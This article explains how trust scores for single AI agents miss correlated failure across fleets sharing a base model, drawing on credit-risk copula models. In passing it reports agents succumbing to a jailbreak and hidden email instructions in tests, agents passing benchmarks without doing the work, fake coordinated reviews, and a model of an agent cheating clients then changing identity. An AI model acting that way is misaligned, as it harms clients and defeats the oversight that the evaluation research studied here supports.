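# Why trust scores for single AI agents can hide correlated failure across a fleet that shares a base model

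## Individual scores and joint failure: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or moving money. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model surrounded by software that gives it tools, a memory and ways to communicate. That language model is the agent's base model, and many agents can run on the same one. A trust score is a number that rates one agent's reliability or safety based on its own tests, history or reviews. A fleet is a set of agents whose combined failures matter to one operator, insurer or market.

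Each trust score describes a single agent. The operator of a fleet also needs to know the rate of joint failure, meaning how often many agents fail in the same period, and testing one agent doesn't measure that. Agents that share a base model have a reason to fail together because they share its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists correlated failure among such agents as a risk, with the caveat that evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

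Suppose a company runs 100 customer-service agents on one base model. Each has a trust score of 99%, which here means a 1% chance of failing on any given day. An agent fails if it makes at least one serious error, such as paying a refund the company does not owe. Real scores seldom translate into a probability this neatly, but the simplification makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### What the scores determine

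If each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the fleet averages one failure a day, whether or not the failures are correlated. The individual scores therefore determine the expected number of failures, but nothing else about the count. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (Palaisti, 2026) makes the same point about borrowers: individual probabilities determine the expected number of defaults, and the joint distribution determines the rest.

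If the agents fail independently, the company sees no failures on 37% of days and exactly one on another 37%. Five or more agents fail about once in 290 days, and ten or more about once in 13 million days. If all 100 agents always fail together, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and every agent fails on the remaining day. The average is still one failure a day, and each agent's 99% score is still accurate.

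### Two agents and the failure correlation

The whole problem is already there with two agents. Write p for the individual failure probability, here 1%. The chance that both agents fail on the same day is

P(both fail) = p² + covariance.

The p² term is the probability that both agents fail on the same day if their failures are independent, and the covariance is the difference between the true probability and p². Suppose each agent fails on 1 day in 100. If their failures are independent, the covariance is zero and both fail on 1 day in 10,000. If they always fail together, the covariance is 0.0099 and both fail on 1 day in 100. The joint risk is a hundred times higher in the second case, even though the agents' individual scores are the same. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a more general form of the formula for two agents with unequal reliabilities.

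Covariance is hard to interpret by itself because its possible size depends on p. Dividing it by p(1−p), the largest value it can take when both agents have the same p, gives the failure correlation φ:

φ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1−p)].

The correlation between two agents' failures is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In credit risk, *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (Wunderer, 2017) calls this quantity the default correlation. The paper distinguishes it from the asset correlation, which links the hidden continuous variables behind the defaults and has a different numerical value.

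Even a very small φ can matter a great deal when failures are rare. The definition of φ implies that joint failure is 1 + φ(1−p)/p times as likely as it would be under independence. For the company's agents, this factor is 1 + 99φ. A correlation of 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the chance that two agents fail together, and a correlation of 0.05 multiplies it by about six. If the agents were ten times more reliable, with p at 0.1%, a correlation of 0.05 would multiply it by about 51. For a given φ, the relative error from assuming independence grows as trust scores improve.

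Comparing values of φ across pairs can mislead because, as Wunderer's bounds imply, φ can reach 1 only if both units have the same failure probability. If one agent fails 1% of the time and another fails 2%, their φ cannot exceed about 0.70, even if the second fails whenever the first does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that such differences can reverse the apparent ranking of two experimental conditions.

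### From two agents to a fleet

For a fleet of N agents with the same p and the same φ between every pair, the fraction that fails on a given day has mean p and variance

p(1−p) [1/N + (1 − 1/N)φ].

Wunderer derives this for pools of loans. The failed fraction is an average of N yes-or-no outcomes, so its variance is a sum over all N² ordered pairs of agents, divided by N². N of those pairs match an agent with itself, with a correlation of 1, and produce the 1/N term. The other N(N−1) pairs match two different agents, with correlation φ, and produce the rest.

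The 1/N term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the φ term does not. The shrinking is ordinary diversification, the reason an insurer prefers many small policies to one large one. With φ at zero, the standard deviation of the failed fraction falls from about 1% of the fleet at 100 agents to 0.1% at 10,000. With φ at 0.05, it falls only from 2.4% to 2.2%, and adding more agents barely reduces it further. At that φ, 100 agents have about as much spread as 17 independent agents, and a fleet of any size has at least as much spread as 20 independent agents.

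The variance does not determine the shape of the distribution, as two more versions of the company's fleet show. In the hard-days fleet, the agents get questions that the base model handles badly on one day in 100, and each agent fails with probability 50% that day. On other days the probability is about 0.5%. In the outage fleet, something stops all 100 agents about one day in 405, and on other days each fails independently with a probability of about 0.76%. In both fleets, each agent's overall failure probability is 1% and φ is 0.245.

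| Fleet of 100 agents, p = 1% | φ | Average failures a day | Days with no failure | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 37% | 1 day in 13 million | practically never |
| Hard days | 0.245 | 1 | 60% | 1 day in 100 | practically never |
| Outage | 0.245 | 1 | 47% | 1 day in 405 | 1 day in 405 |
| Always together | 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |

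Only the outage fleet ever has all its agents fail at once, but an operator who knew every score and the exact correlation could not tell it from the hard-days fleet. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a similar case with two joint distributions for three agents. Each agent succeeds 60% of the time in both distributions, and every pair succeeds together at the same rate in both, but all three succeed together 39% of the time in one and 33% in the other. Because scores and correlation don't determine how often all the agents fail together, estimating that rate requires a further assumption. In credit risk, the standard way to make this assumption is with a copula model, which joins individual probabilities into a joint distribution.

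Counterintuitively, every dependent fleet in the table also has more days with no failure than the independent one. Palaisti proves for the standard credit model that, with p fixed, more dependence raises both the probability that nobody defaults and the probability that everybody does. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) shows the corresponding pattern for loan counts, with more probability on both low and high numbers. A dependent fleet can therefore look better to the company than its scores suggest for long periods. Almost three out of four 30-day periods in the hard-days fleet contain no hard day, and during those periods the agents fail at about half the rate their scores imply.

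### When dependence helps and when it hurts

Whether the independence assumption is too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on what the operator needs from the agents.

Some work runs as a chain in which every agent must succeed. Reid and colleagues mention customer service divided among agents for triage, troubleshooting and escalation. If three such agents each have a 1% failure probability, the chain succeeds 97.0% of the time when they fail independently and 99% of the time when they always fail together, because the failures then fall on the same cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that for two agents, the chain's reliability exceeds the product of the individual reliabilities by exactly the covariance. Multiplying the reliabilities of a chain therefore gives a cautious estimate when the agents' failures are positively dependent.

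The same covariance also makes agents less effective as checks on each other. Suppose each agent fails on 1 day in 100, and a second agent checks every refund the first one proposes, so that a wrong payment goes out only if both fail. If their failures were independent, this would happen on 1 day in 10,000. If the agents have the same blind spots, it happens on closer to 1 day in 100, and at that rate the checker adds cost but no protection. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that classical results on combining several models assume independent errors, while language-model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways.

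Correlated failure also makes majority votes less reliable, by an amount that depends on the quality of the agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a vote among three agents that are each right only 61% of the time, where at least two must be right. If the agents fail independently, the vote fails 33.8% of the time. Under a joint distribution that matches the association they measured between agents on one model, it fails about 37% of the time, a fairly modest increase. The relative increase can be far larger with the company's 99% agents, since the vote fails 0.03% of the time if they fail independently and 1% of the time if they always fail together. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. If the other two agents fail whenever the strongest of the three does, the vote can never be more reliable than the strongest agent alone.

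Often the agents neither form a chain nor back each other up, and what matters is the total damage. If each failure costs the company a $50 refund, the average bill is $50 a day in every row of the table, and an operator with enough cash to ignore bad days can safely work from the trust scores alone. That stops being true once losses become ruinous above some threshold. Say the company has enough human staff to take over from nine agents but not from ten. Under independence it would cross that line about once in 36,000 years. In the hard-days fleet it does so every hundred days or so. (If even one failure were intolerable the fleet would be a chain again, and dependence would be welcome.)

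Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, thinks the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure further upstream that caused a thousand losses at once. He is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

### Common factors, common shocks and contagion

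Agents can fail together for different reasons. A common factor is a shared influence that raises or lowers every agent's failure probability at the same time, like the difficult questions in the hard-days fleet. A common shock is a single event that hits all exposed agents at once, like the stoppage in the outage fleet. Contagion is the spread of failure from one agent to another through a connection between them, as when one agent writes a false statement into a customer's file and the next agent relies on it.

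Researchers model each cause differently. Wunderer represents a common factor by giving every borrower a creditworthiness index with two parts, one shared by all borrowers and one specific to each. A borrower defaults when its index drops below a threshold. Tunctürk and colleagues represent a common shock by splitting an agent's failure probability into one part for failures that hit all the agents at once and another for independent failures. In the contagion model in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026), a borrower defaults either by itself or, if it has no protection, because at least one infectious default has occurred elsewhere in the pool.

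Different causes may produce the same daily count of failures but call for different remedies. Reid and colleagues separate agents that talk each other into an error from agents that make the same error because of how the system was built. Cutting communication between agents would stop an error from spreading but would not fix a shared blind spot. A common factor also doesn't have to come from the base model. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared different models' answers to 27,842 test items and found that most of their joint failure was consistent with some items being hard for all of them.

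In a study reported by Cueto (2026) in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen classify the risk by its source. They use "concentration" for companies' reliance on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, where one disruption affects all of them. Their example is the faulty cybersecurity update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, a common shock that did not directly involve AI. They use "correlation" for separate systems failing in similar ways because they have similar data or design, even without a common provider. The company with 100 agents on one base model is exposed to both. Moving half of the agents to a second provider would reduce the concentration but might leave much of the correlation.

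### Why 2008 is the comparison

Credit rating agencies met this problem on a very large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, point out that the agencies had built their expertise on the debt of single companies, which they could rate without considering whether defaults were correlated. The agencies then began to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities paid from a pool of loans or bonds and sold in slices called tranches. The senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are used up, so its safety depends on how defaults cluster. Coval and colleagues give the example of two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and a senior tranche that fails only if both do. The tranche has a 1% chance of default if the bonds are uncorrelated and a 10% chance if they are perfectly correlated,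 which is the same calculation as for two agents, with a larger p. Even if both bonds are rated correctly, the estimated default risk of the tranche can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. The agencies did include correlation in their models, but the values they assumed for mortgages proved far too low.

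## How trust scores for single agents are computed

Some trust scores are based on tests of the agent, some on reviews from its clients, and some only on who pays it.

### Scores from tests

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source test framework developed under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The software records an agent's activity during a test task, including its prompt, tool calls and final answer. Ten modules then score different aspects of that record from 0 to 100, partly with fixed checks and partly with a language model as a judge. The composite trust score is a weighted sum of the ten scores.

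The table works this out for an imaginary refund agent, using the framework's default weights.

| Component | What it checks | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | The prompt still matches the user's intent | 0.15 | 95 | 14.25 |
| Tool correctness | The tools returned true results | 0.15 | 100 | 15.00 |
| Planner | The plan was logical and efficient | 0.10 | 90 | 9.00 |
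| Tool selection | The agent called the right tools | 0.10 | 95 | 9.50 |
| Tool invocation | It gave them the right inputs | 0.10 | 90 | 9.00 |
| Alignment | Its safety reasoning was sound | 0.10 | 90 | 9.00 |
| Memory | It retrieved the right memories | 0.08 | 85 | 6.80 |
| Tool faithfulness | Its answer matched the tools' output | 0.08 | 95 | 7.60 |
| Security | It resisted attacks | 0.08 | 25 | 2.00 |
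| Execution integrity | It kept to the expected steps | 0.06 | 90 | 5.40 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 87.55 |

A score of 87.55 is generous for an agent that gave in to an attack. Nag and colleagues cap the composite at 30 whenever security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, so that nine good components can't make up for one very bad one. The refund agent therefore gets 30. If its security score had been 30 instead of 25, the cap would not have applied and it would have received 87.95. The weights are provisional, and nobody has yet calibrated them against real failures.

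Nag and colleagues ran five models through nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6, with the other three between 22.6 and 57.6. GPT-5 scored at least 90 on seven tasks and exactly 30 on the other two, a jailbreak and an email containing hidden instructions, so its average is not close to any of its individual scores. Each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the tested models, was the judge. The framework also labels behaviour separately, and it classed Claude Sonnet 5 as having complied unsafely on the email task even though its composite score there was 91. The labels may be at fault, since Claude Sonnet 5 got the same one on a trip-planning task that contained no attack.

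Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a narrower test of whether an agent keeps to the job it advertises. Agents often publish a "card" listing their skills, which other agents rely on when they assign work. AgentTrust reads the card and generates test requests. A weather agent might get a question about today's weather in Paris, a request to schedule a meeting, and a near miss such as how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, and the software checks which tools the agent used. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, its score for that request is halved. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's overall trust score to zero, even if its written answer was a refusal.

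Red Hat excludes tool errors from the AgentTrust score because they reflect the reliability of the backend, not the agent's behaviour. That is fair when rating one agent, but a backend failure that stops every agent in a fleet at once is a common shock, and it would not lower any of their scores. Red Hat also acknowledges that the judge and the agent may share failure modes. If the judge has the same blind spot as a fleet's base model, it will miss the same error in every agent, and all their scores will be too high.

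*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software meant to make benchmark results more dependable. It re-runs the benchmark's grader on the saved output, looks for agents that passed without doing the work, and repeats the test to see whether the score is consistent.

Once an agent is at work, its graded results can replace the tests. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores an agent in each field of work by dividing its correct results by its total. While the agent is inactive, this score moves halfway back to 50% every 30 days. High-stakes decisions use the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead, which penalises short records. With 99 correct results out of 100, an agent gets 94.6%, and with 990 out of 1,000 it gets 98.2%. The interval treats the results as independent trials, so if an agent's errors come in clusters,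 100 results are weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

### Scores from reviews

A client may have to deal with an agent that nobody it trusts has tested. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for this situation on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The standard has three registries: one for agents' identities, one for client feedback, and one for independent checks of agents' work. It leaves scoring to others. In the current version, a review consists of a number and up to two free-form tags, such as "uptime". The feedback registry can return a plain average, but the reader has to choose which reviewers to include and may also filter by tag. Two readers can therefore get different scores for the same agent from the same reviews.

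In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. They also downloaded the files the entries pointed to and examined related payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
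| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Unrelated people can get their first funds from the same exchange, so this doesn't prove fraud. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and tags, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

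Even honest reviews would be hard to average. Under the same tag, some reviewers graded out of 5 and others out of 100, and more than 700 entries on Base were revenue figures. The registry also accepts almost any number, so a single extreme review can swamp the rest. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. One extra review, costing $0.0027, was enough to raise a typical agent's average on Base above 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of means, proof of a real transaction, and a limit on the influence of reviewers with the same funder.

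A language model can also do the reviewing. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports an experiment on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in which one language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 agents. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their upvotes (0.03). The ratings and upvotes evidently measure different things, though we can't tell from the correlation alone which is the better guide. Because one model rated every agent, any bias it has affects all 5,000 scores.

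### Scores from payments

Payments are harder to fake than reviews because paying a stranger costs money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses payments to rate sellers on x402, a payment system through which AI agents buy online services, typically for about a cent. The data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026.

Anduin scores a new seller separately for each buyer, using payments from other customers who have bought from both the new seller and a seller the buyer already knows. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a familiar seller. A second customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to the new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. The simplest version of Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from the buyer to the new seller. The buyer's $4 payment limits the flow, so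 the new seller scores 4.

That version produces many ties, so Ramji and colleagues also tried two looser ones. If each of the other customers can draw on the buyer's $4 separately, one contributes 4 and the other 1, for a score of 5. If they pool their allowances, the buyer's limit rises to $8 and the newcomer scores 8.

In all three versions, an attacker can create any number of fake customers, but they add nothing to the attacker's score until they have spent real money with sellers the buyer already uses. The score can never exceed that spending, provided the attacker doesn't control one of those sellers.

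Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later tried a new seller. For about 23% of them, the pooled version's top-ranked seller was the one they chose. Simply counting shared customers did equally well, but an attacker could have paid $358 to rank first for all 813 buyers, compared with $8,259 under the pooled version. Anduin's advantage is therefore its resistance to manipulation. The test measures only which seller buyers chose next, and a popular seller may still do poor work.

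### How scores turn into permissions

Some designs use a score to decide how much an agent is allowed to do. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) outlines an untested system of this kind for agents that do software work. It keeps a separate record for each type of work and gives more weight to results that passed stricter checks. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success. Another has completed only 50 but has also done 30 security audits, with 85% success under expert review. The second agent gets the next security audit because the first agent's debugging record doesn't count towards audit work. The system would also give agents with better records wider access to data and tools.

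*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes graduated authority, in which an agent's freedom to act depends on how much it is trusted. An agent with low trust works under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation works with little intervention. For routine, reversible tasks, an agent whose reputation is above a set threshold can get standing permissions. In areas such as healthcare, it would get access only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system automatically revokes its permissions.

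This makes sense for one agent but can go wrong for a fleet. Suppose the company with 100 refund agents requires human approval for every refund by an agent scoring below 98 but lets agents above 98 pay up to $500 on their own. The agents share a base model and will probably get similar test results, so they may all pass the threshold at about the same time. The whole fleet would then be able to pay refunds of up to $500 without human approval. If a shared error led every agent to make one wrong $500 payment, the company would lose $50,000. Automatic revocation would come only after the first failures had lowered the scores, and it might then shut down all 100 agents together.

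Agents and their owners can also earn scores they don't deserve. They can buy fake reviews or, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, take only easy jobs. They can also change identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat its clients once, abandon its name and start again. The agent does better by staying honest only if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. It would lose the future business attached to its old name, the cost of starting over and any deposit it had put down. Where new names are cheap and a reputation is quick to rebuild, the threat of losing one may not keep the agent honest.

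### What the scores leave out

Even with better tests and honest reviews, these scores would not show whether agents fail together, partly because most of the schemes do not record what the agents have in common.

| Scheme | What it records about the agent's design | What enters the score |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAudit | Base model, prompt, tools | Whether the prompt was intact and the tool use correct, but not which model the agent runs on |
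| AgentTrust | Declared skills, tools used | Whether the tools fit the declared skills |
| ERC-8004 | Description and service addresses; a review may also name a tool or task | Only the reviewers' numbers, which the reader can filter |
| Anduin | None | Only who paid whom, how much and when |
| AgentReputation | None | Results by type of work, strength of checks, age and disputes |

None of the five has a separate entry for the supplier of the base model, although AgentAudit's record of the model would usually reveal it. Anduin can't always distinguish between agents, because several may pay from the same wallet.

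In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model, even though the model can greatly change how the agent behaves. The reply was that services that depend on a particular model should choose a form of validation that can verify it, and that others could rely on reputation. But the validation registry was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data.

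The registry's agent descriptions contain some indirect clues. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents, and 50 texts accounted for 77% of those descriptions. Agents with identical descriptions may well be copies of one design, though many of these registrations are not working services. A reader could group the copies, but this would not change each agent's average.

By recording the base model, an operator could see which agents might fail together. Measuring how often they do requires comparing their results on the same tasks or over the same period. The next table shows two fleets of four agents that each attempt the same four tasks.

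| Fleet | Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 75% |
| Scattered | 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass | 75% |
| Scattered | 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| Scattered | 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% |
| Scattered | Number failing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Clustered | 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
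| Clustered | 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| Clustered | 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| Clustered | 4 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| Clustered | Number failing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | |

All eight agents score 75%. In the scattered fleet, three of the four agents succeed on any given task, while in the clustered fleet all four fail the third task. Agent 3 has the same record in both fleets, although it fails alone in the scattered fleet and with every other agent in the clustered one. Any score based only on that record must therefore be the same in both, whatever weights, caps or time decay the formula uses.

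Sometimes the data needed to detect shared failures already exist, but averaging discards them. Nag and colleagues publish each model's score on each of nine tasks. GPT-5 scored 30 on two tasks, and Sarvam 105B scored 30 or less on four, including those two. Nine tasks are far too few to conclude much from this overlap, but the models' averages, 80.6 and 57.6, do not show it at all.

Review data are usually too sparse for such a comparison. The average rated agent on Ethereum has two reviews, and few reviews identify the task reviewed.

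### When a score for one agent is enough

One defense of these scores is that they are meant for choosing one agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as a way to filter candidates for a task. The defense holds for a client who hires one agent for one job and bears only the loss from that job. Someone who needs a contract translated wants the most reliable translator and has no reason to care whether a thousand other agents would misread the same clause. The defense also holds for an operator who can absorb the losses on the worst days and cares only about the average loss.

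Trust scores for single agents can mislead a client who is choosing a second agent to check the first. Suppose the first agent fails 1% of the time. One candidate checker also fails 1% of the time, but half of its failures are on cases where the first agent fails too. Another fails 3% of the time, independently of the first agent. Both agents fail in 1 case in 200 with the higher-scoring checker, but in only about 1 in 3,300 with the lower-scoring one. A client who chose by score would pick the checker that lets through about 17 times as many errors.

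The defence also fails for an insurer or anyone else exposed to the choices of many clients. If the highest-scoring agents all run on one base model, each client can reasonably pick one of them, and the insurer ends up covering agents that may fail together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a small number of base models could create a single point of failure, but none of the reputation methods they describe takes an agent's base model into account.

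## How copulas model loans that default together

A lender with a hundred correctly rated loans still has to assume something about how their defaults are linked. With a copula, the lender can make that assumption separately from the individual default probabilities.

### Sklar's theorem

The distribution function F₁(x) of a quantity X₁ gives the probability that X₁ is at most x. A joint distribution function F(x₁, x₂) gives the probability that X₁ is at most x₁ and X₂ is at most x₂. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that any joint distribution splits into the individual distributions and a copula C:

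F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

The formula also works in the other direction. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) explain in *The Devil is in the Tails* that anyone can choose a set of individual distributions, choose a copula separately, and combine them into a valid joint distribution.

If we replace two companies' profits with their percentiles, a profit in the bottom 3% becomes 0.03 or less. Each company's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever its profits looked like. The copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles, so it describes only how the two companies' profits are linked.

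Suppose each of two borrowers defaults when its profit lands in its worst 1%. The chance that both default is then C(0.01, 0.01), where C is their copula. The independence copula, C(u, v) = uv, gives 1 in 10,000, and the copula for perfect dependence, C(u, v) = min(u, v), gives 1 in 100, the same figures as for two agents. A mixture with 95% weight on independence and 5% on perfect dependence gives about 1 in 1,700. Its failure correlation φ is exactly 0.05, the weight on perfect dependence.

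Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous quantities, and a default is a yes-or-no outcome. Even perfect knowledge of how often two loans that each default with probability p default together would determine the copula at only one point, C(p, p). Many copulas have the same value there but give different probabilities of larger groups defaulting together, as with the hard-days and outage fleets.

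### What David Li's paper contributed

Copulas were decades old when David Li, then at the risk-management firm RiskMetrics Group, applied them to credit. In March 1999, Embrechts gave a talk at Columbia University on the pitfalls of correlation. Donnelly and Embrechts recall Li saying during the coffee break that he wanted to use copula ideas on new credit products such as CDOs.

Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, objected to the usual practice of asking only whether two companies default within the same year. The choice of one year is arbitrary, and many credit contracts last longer. Li instead modelled the time until each company defaults, as actuaries model the time until a policyholder dies. The method has three steps:

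1. Work out a distribution of default times for each company separately, preferably from the market prices of its debt.
2. Draw one hidden number for each company from normal distributions that are correlated with each other, and convert each number to a percentile.
3. Read off the default time at that percentile of the company's own distribution.

For example, suppose a company has a constant default rate of about 1% a year and its hidden value is drawn as −1.5. 6.7% of draws are lower than that, and the company has a 6.7% chance of defaulting within 6.9 years, so its simulated default comes at 6.9 years. Correlating the draws across companies makes early defaults cluster without changing any single company's distribution of default times.

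The copula in step 2 is the Gaussian copula, the dependence pattern of jointly normal variables. Li showed that CreditMetrics, a portfolio model from the same firm, already used this copula without naming it. *Modelling Dependent Defaults* (Frey and McNeil, 2001) showed that the rival model from the company KMV uses it too. Over a fixed period, all three models give the same distribution of defaults if they start from the same individual default probabilities and correlations.

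One of Li's examples is a two-year contract that pays $1 when the first of five companies defaults. If the companies default independently, the contract is worth about 58 cents. If they always default together, it is worth about 16 cents, the same as a contract on one company, because five simultaneous defaults trigger only one payment. Each company's default probability is the same in both cases.

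Li's paper derives individual default probabilities from market prices and takes correlations from CreditMetrics' estimates for companies' asset values. The best-known popular account of the paper, *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), instead reports that Li worked out the correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default.

### The one-factor Gaussian model

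A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairs, and a full Gaussian copula needs a correlation for each pair. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) describe in *Credit Models and the Crisis* how traders replaced all 7,750 correlations with a single one. The resulting model is simple enough to work through by hand.

Each borrower's hidden variable X is a two-part index like Wunderer's, and lenders often interpret it as the value of the borrower's assets:

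X = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Z.

M is the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and takes one value a year for all borrowers. Z is the borrower's own luck and takes a separate value for each borrower. Both are standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so X is standard normal too. Any two borrowers share only M, so the correlation between their hidden variables is ρ, the latent correlation.

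Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A borrower defaults if X falls below Φ⁻¹(p), which is −2.326 when p is 1%. Changing ρ does not change this threshold or the individual default probability.

Now suppose the year's value of M is known. The borrower then defaults only if its own luck is bad enough to carry X below the threshold, which means

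Z < (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ).

The probability of default given M is therefore

p(M) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ) ).

With ρ = 0.2 and a bad year of M = −2, the numerator is −2.326 + 0.447 × 2 = −1.432. Dividing by √0.8 = 0.894 gives −1.601, and Φ(−1.601) is 5.5%. A loan whose average default probability is 1% therefore has a 5.5% probability of defaulting in that year.

| Common factor M | Chance of a year at least this bad | Default probability, ρ = 0.2 | Default probability, ρ = 0.5 |
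|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| −1 | 16% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 13.5% | 38.6% |

Both columns average 1% over all years. With ρ at 0.5, half of all years have a default probability below 0.05%, and a few years with much higher probabilities bring the average up to 1%. Once M is fixed, the loans default independently of each other, which makes the model easy to compute.

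### Ten defaults among a hundred loans

If 100 loans each have a 1% chance of defaulting in a year and defaults are independent, the chance that at least ten default is about 8 in 100 million, the same 1 in 13 million as for 100 independent agents. The probability of exactly ten defaults is the number of ways to choose ten loans from 100 (about 1.73 × 10¹³) times 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰, or 7.0 in 100 million. Eleven or more defaults add another 0.6 in 100 million.

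For dependent loans, Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives a shortcut that becomes exact as the pool grows. In a very large pool the borrowers' own luck averages out, so the fraction of loans that default in a given year is simply p(M). More than a fraction x of the pool defaults whenever M is low enough to push p(M) above x. Setting p(M) = x and solving for M gives

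P(more than x default) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ ).

For x = 10%, Φ⁻¹(x) is −1.282. The two calculations run as follows:

- With ρ = 0.2, the numerator is −2.326 + 0.894 × 1.282 = −1.180. Dividing by 0.447 gives −2.639, and Φ(−2.639) is 0.42%.
- With ρ = 0.5, the numerator is −2.326 + 0.707 × 1.282 = −1.420. Dividing by 0.707 gives −2.008, and Φ(−2.008) is 2.2%.

But 100 loans is a fairly small pool. *An analytic approach to credit risk* (Lucas, Klaassen and Spreij, 1999) found that a limit of this kind needs at least 300 fairly similar loans to be adequate. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) gives an exact formula for any number of loans. For each value of M, it treats the loans as independent with default probability p(M), then averages over all values of M. For the 100 loans, this raises the answers to 0.73% and 2.5%, because chance defaults by individual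 borrowers matter more in a smaller pool and because the exact count also includes years with exactly ten defaults.

Vasicek suggests replacing ρ with ρ + (1−ρ)/n as a quick correction for a small pool of n equal loans. Here the correction raises 0.42% only to 0.47%, well short of 0.73%, because the approximation behind it is inaccurate when p is small.

| 100 loans, p = 1% | Independent | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
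|---|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two given loans both default | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,950 | 1 in 770 |
| Ten or more default, large-pool limit | 0 | 0.42% | 2.2% |
| Ten or more default, exact | 0.000008% | 0.73% | 2.5% |

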